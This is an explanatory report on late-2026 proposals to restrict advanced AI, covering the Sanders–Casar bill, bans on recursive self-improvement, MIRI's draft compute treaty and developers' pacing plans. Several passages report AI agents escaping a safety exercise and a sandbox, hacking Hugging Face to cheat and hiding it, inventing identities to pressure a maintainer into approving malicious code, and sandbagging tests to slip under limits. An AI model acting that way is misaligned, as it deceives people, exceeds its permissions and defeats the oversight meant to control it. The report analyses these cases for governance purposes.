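### The argument that the bill already bans today's AI

Del Schlangen argued in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now, and that the sponsors' own description of today's models shows this without METR's numbers. In announcing the bill, the sponsors had said that these models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". The bill lists both traits. Schlangen accepted that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

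A politician's press release doesn't prove what a model can do, and a court could decide that "automate" means automating the whole research process. But Schlangen's argument is stronger on the other traits than on research. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI systems escaped control and hacked into other companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. During a British government test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. It would be hard to argue that these systems can't hack or deceive.

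Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, a person is generally reckless if they knowingly ignore a serious risk. An engineer who has read METR's report and keeps training the next model could fit that description without wanting to build anything illegal.

Neither sponsor is known to have answered the article. Casar had said earlier that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but those remarks concern the pause, not the ban on traits. The sponsors' summary suggests a partial answer, because the new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities". An existing model might stay legal if its developer could remove the trait. But a model that can find security flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner, so removing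 the trait could also remove much of what customers pay for.

The sponsors might also accept Schlangen's conclusion. They cited the escaped agents and the automated research as reasons for the law, and Casar said that Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". On that view, a law that didn't cover the systems in those incidents would fail to do what it was meant to do. But the bill would then make little sense as a whole, because it offers companies charters to develop advanced AI under supervision, yet a company whose model has one of the traits would commit a crime by possessing it.

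### Why the sponsors might want broad wording

A narrow definition is easier to get around, as DuPont's switch from PFOA to GenX showed. An AI developer could make a similar change much faster. If a law banned any single model that could run a research project from start to finish, a company could divide the work among four models, none of which could do it alone. If a law set a maximum test score, the company could train its model to do badly on the test. The bill's traits describe what a system could do in the world, so they would still apply after such changes.

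How broad a definition should be also depends on the harm that could result if it is too narrow. Lawmakers who define PFAS too narrowly can add the missing chemicals later, though people exposed in the meantime will be harmed. But if the bill's sponsors are right about superintelligence, there may be no chance to correct a definition that let one through. A lawmaker who believes this will accept a definition that also bans a good deal of harmless activity.

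However, broad wording creates its own problem for competition. If every leading developer is already breaking the law, the government has to choose whom to prosecute, and a company's fate may depend on its relations with the administration. A ban enforced that way no longer holds every developer to the same limit. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has supported a federal AI agency since 2023, warns that the bill would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. If the law survives, prosecutors and judges may read the traits narrowly because the penalties are so severe, as the European Commission has asked authorities to do with the AI Act's bans.

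In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that would let developers continue to build narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier. To build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would first have to show a capable independent authority that they had sufficient control and oversight. Like the proposed PFAS ban, this would shift the burden of proof to the companies, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a model had a forbidden trait. But the authority would still have to judge what counts as "sufficient", and a developer could not know in advance how much evidence would satisfy it.

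### Banning recursive self-improvement

Casar has also proposed a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. On November 6, the day after METR published its assessment, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview released five days later, he said that a "skinny bill" on this alone would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support. In September, his colleague Ro Khanna had planned a temporary ban, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

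Asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. But that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A separate law would need a definition, and each obvious candidate has a flaw:

- **AI that changes itself.** This would miss a model that designs its successor, which is how most researchers expect the process to work.
- **AI that helps build better AI.** This would cover a programmer at an AI company who uses a coding assistant, and so nearly all current AI development.
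- **AI that improves AI without human approval.** A group of scientists proposed a rule like this in a statement known as the Beijing consensus. A company could comply by paying someone to approve every change without understanding it.
- **AI that speeds up research beyond a set rate.** Regulators would then depend on estimates like METR's, in which the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3.

Human approval is probably the best starting point, because an inspector can check whether a person reviewed a change and had the time and information to reject it. But it would become harder to defend as models improved. If AI proposed a thousand changes a day, a developer that reviewed each one carefully would fall behind one that approved them in batches, unless the law set a standard for the review.

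### What AI researchers think of red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews in which the lead researcher asked 25 AI researchers about limits of this kind. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

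Despite this concern, participants split over whether governments or developers should set red lines, limits that would trigger a major response if an AI system crossed them. Almost all favored more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often without being asked. Even supporters of red lines saw difficulties in implementing them.

It is difficult to draw a line that is both precise and relevant. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people are worried about. The Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10^25 operations is concrete, and an auditor could check it from a developer's records. But a model trained with more computing power isn't always more dangerous, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less. The ability to greatly accelerate AI research, another of the bill's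 criteria, is much more closely tied to the danger, but nobody can say exactly when a model has it.

The study's own definitions show how much wording matters. Field and colleagues described automated research systems to participants as those "able to meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. The leading models of late 2026 clearly do that. An earlier definition, also cited in the study, required a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. METR's findings suggest that no model had reached that level by October.

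Participants raised two other problems. A scientist at a frontier company said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that developers were obeying the rules, and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that a limit set too early could block useful work, while one set too late would be useless when governments needed it. Another frontier scientist thought AI might pass a threshold such as automating research without much happening, which would make the limit look "pretty silly" afterwards. METR's report partly supports this, since progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed and METR still judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. Supporters of an early limit could answer that a doubling is the kind of warning the limit is supposed to give.

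The study can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Only 25 of the 182 people the team invited agreed to take part, many of them because they had published on the subject or knew someone involved in the study. One author alone developed the categories for the answers, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so some participants may have since changed their minds.

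Seventeen of the 25 thought companies or governments would increasingly keep their strongest research systems for internal use. A ban on sales would not affect such a system, and a company that kept it would gain a larger lead than one that sold it to everyone. The bill covers these systems by banning possession and internal deployment, but a breach might go undetected unless someone inside the company reported it.

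### A ban in one country

The bill would bind everyone in the United States, including people who use foreign models. An American company could not lawfully switch to a Chinese model with a banned trait, so foreign developers would lose their legal American customers too. But because the bill forbids development as well as sale, American companies could not make such systems for customers abroad either, and foreign developers could take over that business.

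To limit this leakage, the bill would make it national policy to seek international agreements and to use measures such as export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. The new department would work with the State Department on a worldwide ban. But this policy wouldn't oblige China to sign an agreement. Export controls could make superintelligence more expensive for other countries to develop. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, though, they would encourage countries to join a ban only if joining exempted them from the controls.

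Opponents say the American ban would give China the lead. Marcus calls a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind", although he is open to a temporary pause. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" and that the United States was far ahead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive wants a more measured approach and has called for an enforceable, verifiable deal with China.

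This objection is much stronger against the permanent ban than against a short pause. If the United States is far ahead, it could pause for a while and still lead, but a permanent ban would eventually erase any lead. The pause could also last a long time, since it would end only when the new department was fully staffed and its rules were ready. Congress could delay the staffing and the rules by refusing to fund the department.

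The sponsors want to act at home without waiting for a treaty. Sanders compares AI development to a race towards a cliff, in which a driver has to brake, not just ease off the gas. If the main danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, the country with the most advanced systems reduces the risk by stopping, whatever other countries do. It could also be the first country harmed by a loss of control. But if a rival continues to the same point, the pause delays the danger by at most the length of the American lead.

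A domestic ban could also help bring about an international one. The prospect of strict domestic rules helped persuade American CFC producers to support a treaty, and American AI companies bound by this bill would likewise have a reason to lobby for a worldwide ban. But they would have an equally strong reason to lobby for repeal, and unlike DuPont, they would have no substitute product to sell if the ban spread.

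Much depends on how strongly China wants superintelligence. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees had contact with Chinese AI researchers and reported widespread doubt in China that AI could trigger an explosive increase in its own abilities. One professor from China said that the country's companies were "very application oriented" and mainly wanted to make money. The study treats these impressions as speculative, and they are more than a year old. If they are still accurate, an American ban would carry less risk than its opponents fear, because China would not be racing as hard. But a government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept inspections, and both Khanna and the Alliance for Secure AI consider some form of verification essential to a deal.

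## A draft treaty that limits computing power instead of capability

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes in detail what a verified deal with China could look like. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction. Under their draft treaty, published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

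The draft defines superintelligence much as the US bill does, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would not have to apply that definition, because any unauthorized AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. The main limit is on the amount of computation used in training. The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

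### What the draft would forbid

The treaty measures training in floating-point operations. One such operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

| Training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Medium | 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Large | Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 | Banned |

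The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by then. Anyone can download many of these models, so a treaty could not recall them. People could keep using them, but the separate limit on further training would stop developers from improving them much.

A developer planning a medium-sized training run would first have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body, and could use only methods on an approved list. Either inspector could refuse, so American and Chinese officials could block training runs by each other's companies.

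Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Companies could still own the chips and run existing models on them.

The treaty also restricts research, because better methods can make a model more capable without extra computation. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers spread training across hidden sites, or produce better AI chips. Member countries could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibits. Research on a single application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. These rules are less precise than the draft's numerical limits, because officials would have to judge whether a new training method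 improves capability "significantly".

### Counting operations before a model exists

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, comparing its prediction with the real token and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 operations, which the treaty would allow with approval. Training it on 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^24, which the treaty would ban.

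An inspector can check this figure against the hardware. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second in a common low-precision format. They would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The draft treaty sets the limit at 16 chips partly because an unmonitored cluster that small would take too long to be a practical way around the ban.

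Both calculations can be done before the model exists, because the developer chooses the model's size and data in advance and the chips have a known speed. A company cannot lower its count by using less precise numbers, because the treaty counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The count covers every process that changes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and learning by trial and error. It excludes the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. Many recent models perform better when they spend longer on a problem, so a developer could gain some capability without using any of its limit.

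### How a fixed limit erodes

Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, that capability would need an eighth as much. A legal training run at the limit of 10^24 operations would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10^24 operations to train today.

Published estimates suggest faster erosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, the requirement would fall roughly 20-fold in three years. A fixed limit of 10^24 operations would then permit models as capable as those that take 2 × 10^25 operations today, about twice the level at which the US bill would pause development. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is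 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the three-year reduction could be anywhere from 6-fold to 256-fold.

Other estimates differ even more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only a 1.6-fold improvement a year when the training data and model size stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets a median of about 10-fold from one method, which it calls "quite unreliable". The highest figure comes from MIRI's own Technical Governance Team, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

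| Yearly improvement | Source | What a 10^24 limit permits after three years, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 4 × 10^24 |
| 2-fold | The example above | 8 × 10^24 |
| 2.7-fold | The 8.4-month estimate | 2 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10^27 |
| 60-fold | MIRI Technical Governance Team | 2 × 10^29 |

The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out gains from better training data, which may account for most of the progress, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. MIRI's figure measures how quickly the cheapest model catches up with a capability that others have reached.

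These rates come from a period when research was unrestricted and computing budgets were growing, so progress under the treaty would probably be slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to a new network design (the transformer) and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more as training gets larger, so a cap on computation would limit gains of this kind. But if the research ban failed, a single discovery could still reduce the computing power needed by as much as years of ordinary progress would.

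The limit on chips would also weaken over time. If the requirement halved every 8.4 months, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to one in less than three years to give the same protection. Eventually the treaty would have to cover home computers, a step Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

The head of the technical body could lower the limits at once, but only for 30 days. The United States and China would both have to approve keeping them lower for longer. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, lets two-thirds of its members tighten the limits on a listed chemical for everyone.

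### Finding the chips

Countries would have 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the 16-chip limit. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. But the authors' own timetable expects the smallest clusters to take about two years:

| H100 chips in cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for finding all such clusters | Useful ways for other countries to find them |
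|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers |

The largest clusters could break the ban fastest, but they are also the hardest to hide. A cluster of about 1,000 chips is a bigger problem, because satellites might miss it and it could still pass the limit in 12 days. Sales records would not help find it if its chips were smuggled. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, enough for at least a hundred such clusters.

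Inside a declared data center, inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model. They could watch with tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between the chips, since training needs much faster connections than ordinary use. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

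For undeclared sites, the draft relies on challenge inspections. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's stated model, avoids this because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

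Both powers would also use their own intelligence services, and employees could report violations. Other members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and nondisclosure agreements could not stop employees from reporting. The draft offers whistleblowers no money, because a government might see a reward as payment for betraying it. Inspectors could interview AI researchers. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, by the authors' estimate, so a secret project that recruited many of them might attract attention.

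### Which parts already exist

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, who also co-wrote the draft, had already assessed many of these tools in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). They rated the technical readiness of 35 measures. They rated 15 high, meaning that no technical obstacle remained, and 12 medium, meaning that significant work was still needed. They rated the other eight low because these had no working prototype or because an important part of the measure was still undefined.

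Shipment tracking, data center inspections, limits on computation and whistleblower programs all rated high. Moving chips into declared facilities rated medium, as did defining and banning dangerous research. Chips that report their location or restrict their own use rated low. The ratings cover only the technology, so a high score for inspections does not mean that China or the United States would admit inspectors.

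The treaty could therefore start with people on site and replace some of them with secure chips later. Scher and colleagues think chips that can resist government tampering would take two to five years to develop. In August 2026, Barnett was still calling for work to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations (*The Closing Window*, 2026).

A more serious gap is that the draft mostly leaves the use of existing models alone, because in August 2025 they did not seem able to speed up superintelligence research substantially. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 makes that assumption doubtful, since it attributed most of a rough doubling in the pace of progress to AI. If existing models can do much of the research, monitoring human researchers achieves less, and inspectors would also have to monitor what people use the models for.

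The 16-chip limit would do little about that. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training, but Barnett points out that it can then run on only a few. A developer also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### Countries that stay out and members that cheat

The authors estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without wider enforcement, might gain a couple of years. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), so an agreement between them would cover most of the largest machines.

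As under the Montreal Protocol, members would restrict trade with countries that stayed out. They would normally refuse to sell those countries AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and could later cut off their access to chips and models over the internet. This could be a strong incentive to join, because the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures about 90% of those chips. China's growing chip industry weakens the threat somewhat, but China would be one of the treaty's leaders.

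A member suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Members could do the same to hardware in countries outside the treaty. The stated justification is self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and a country that had never signed the treaty would be unlikely to accept that a data center counts as one.

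These penalties could deter a small country, but they are much weaker against the United States and China, because each could block the council from finding it in violation. Any punishment would then have to come from the other country, and would be limited to what it was willing to risk against a nuclear-armed rival.

Barnett expects that leaders who feared AI enough to stop their own developers would also act against cheats. Such leaders would be in something like the assurance game described earlier, where each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other. Inspections would therefore matter more than punishment. But a leader who expected to control superintelligence would still be tempted to build it first.

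A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have little reason to give these up. With 100,000 chips, it could exceed the treaty's limit within hours, although training a superintelligence might take far longer.

### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They suggest that countries start by setting up hotlines, telling each other where their data centers are and giving advance notice of large training runs. They also note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted hundreds of nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. That precedent is encouraging but limited, because data centers, unlike missile sites, hold private companies' commercial secrets and run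 services that millions of people use every day.

The paper argues against waiting for clearer signs of danger, as critics might prefer, because nobody can predict when a dangerous capability will appear and a halt becomes much harder to enforce once a dangerous model exists. This is the best argument for limiting computation now, but it also means governments would have to accept the drawbacks before they had proof of the danger.

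The treaty would also concentrate power. It would track researchers, gather chips into fewer places and let two governments decide which larger models anyone may train. The authors answer that superintelligence would be worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling it. They suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. This reply will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it offers little reassurance to a country that would have no vote on the Executive Council.

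A long halt would also delay medical and scientific advances. The draft treaty would keep existing models available and allow exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the limit. But improvements in general-purpose models often help many fields at once, and most of those improvements would stop. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is much smaller could reasonably reject the trade-off.

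The halt would also favor the companies that were ahead when it began. They could keep selling their powerful models, while a newcomer could not legally train one to compete.

### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

On September 22, 2025, two months before MIRI published its draft, a much broader coalition launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The call urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, with "robust enforcement mechanisms." The campaign's suggestions included bans on uses, such as giving AI control over nuclear launches, and on capabilities, such as an AI copying itself without human permission. Governments would have to settle the exact limits.

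That openness probably made the call easier to sign. It began with more than 200 prominent supporters and 50 organizations, according to the OECD, and its website now lists more than 300 people and 90 organizations. MIRI's draft is far more specific, and no government appears to have adopted it.

As of December 5, 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the call asked for, with less than four weeks left. The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the General Assembly approved both in August 2025, before the call began, according to UN India's *Secretary-General Welcomes UNGA Decision to Establish New Mechanisms* (2025). UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". The first Global Dialogue followed in July, and UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue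 Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* lists red lines among the subjects for member states to discuss.

Senior UN officials have since taken up parts of the idea. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026) and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). On November 24 Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for the most advanced AI and common ways to verify its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These speeches may reflect the campaign's influence, but they do not bind any country or developer. Guterres has also called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish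 AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That would be almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

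## AI developers' proposals for a limit that binds them all

Governments have not agreed on a binding limit for advanced AI, but in 2026 several of the companies it would bind began asking for one. They argue, much as Schelling's hockey players did, that each could slow down without falling behind if its rivals had to slow down too.

### The July petition and Amodei's first essay

The employee petition *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort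 to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

OpenAI's Leo Gao put it more strongly in a personal comment, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within five months, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed some of their work unilaterally, though neither stopped.

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and thought a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He believed an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

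Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones. He argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

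Amodei's rivals were broadly sympathetic. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment. It later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported having the ability to slow down, according to one of the petition's signatories. But in late November his company credited self-improvement, the method that worries Amodei, for a leap in its Gemini models.

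### Anthropic's 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole. For the speed limit, it recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later models' capabilities. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version without waiting for Congress or its rivals to act. Either version would only delay each round of self-improvement, whereas Representative Casar has proposed banning recursive self-improvement.

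The time a developer loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research, because researchers can keep using the old model during the wait. Suppose the new model would let them work twice as fast as the old one. In a 14-day wait, they do work that would have taken 7 days with the new model, so they lose 7 days. The table gives other hypothetical cases.

| Research speed with the new model | Days lost to a 14-day wait | Days lost to a 60-day wait | Days lost to a 90-day wait |
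|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 times as fast | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 10 times as fast | 13 | 54 | 81 |

The rule delays research only a little when a new model is slightly better than the last, but by nearly the whole wait when it is much better, so it slows research most where self-improvement is fastest. It also limits how often one improvement can build on another, because each model must wait before it can help develop its successor. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year, and a 90-day wait allows at most four.

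Neither would come close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If every new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would take about eight generations of models to gain one year.

A waiting period is easier to define than a ban on self-improvement, but it still needs an inspector inside the company. Someone has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier" and whether an engineer who uses it is working on capabilities, safety or an ordinary product. A developer might also use an unfinished version of the model before the wait begins. Embedded evaluators could look for this kind of evasion, which is one reason Amodei's first step matters to the others.

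### What the shorter wait says about acting alone

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from rivals and investors. The theory of the competitive penalty predicts such a difference. If research with the new model is twice as fast, a company that waits 90 days while its rivals don't wait falls 45 days behind. If a law makes its rivals wait too, and their models improve at the same rate, the company doesn't fall behind.

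But the gap may have other causes. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and said the period may grow, and a company might start small with any new procedure. Waiting also delays useful products, which costs money even when no rival gains from it. And people who want a law often ask legislators for more than they expect to get. So the gap fits the idea that there is a penalty, but it doesn't show how large the penalty is.

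Anthropic gave up more with its other decision, which was to postpone pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial in a race" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in six weeks.

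So Anthropic was willing to delay one model for three times as long as its waiting period requires. A single delay is easier to bear than a wait after every important model, though, and Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. More than 100 further employees are moving to safety-related work, including several of the most senior people in its capability teams, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's pause in September may also have made the delay less of a competitive disadvantage, since a main rival had just lost time too.

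Investors, at least, did not punish Anthropic immediately. It had gone public earlier in November, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but the shares should have fallen if investors had seen a large and obvious penalty.

Amodei thinks restraint can bring rewards. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". This could reduce the competitive penalty for practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt, such as publishing test results. The losses from a long delay are harder to offset this way, and Amodei says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or large parts of its lead to act on its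 mission.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Also on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

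Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next.

If a test text has three tokens and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of those probabilities is 1/64. Because there are three tokens, we take the cube root, which is 1/4. Perplexity is 1 divided by that number, or 4. This means that, on average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so developers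 who accept a limit promise not to train a model whose perplexity falls below it.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives several of OpenAI's figures. The table's last two columns are calculated from those figures, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms and measures loss per token.

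| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The differences in perplexity look small, and nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score, so whoever sets the limit has to guess how low perplexity can safely go.

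A perplexity limit does solve one problem with limits on computing power, which become less effective as training methods improve. Under a perplexity limit, a developer gains nothing from pretraining more efficiently, because the limit applies to the result. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Developers can also track loss during training and stop when it reaches the limit.

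Altman and Brockman wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not suggest a number, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty for breaking the limit. A company that broke it would risk damage to its reputation, and rivals might retaliate by no longer complying themselves. Stephen Downes, a Canadian commentator on education and technology, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*).

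### Objections to a perplexity limit

Anthropic replied on December 4. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and stressed that loss does not depend on the training that follows pretraining.

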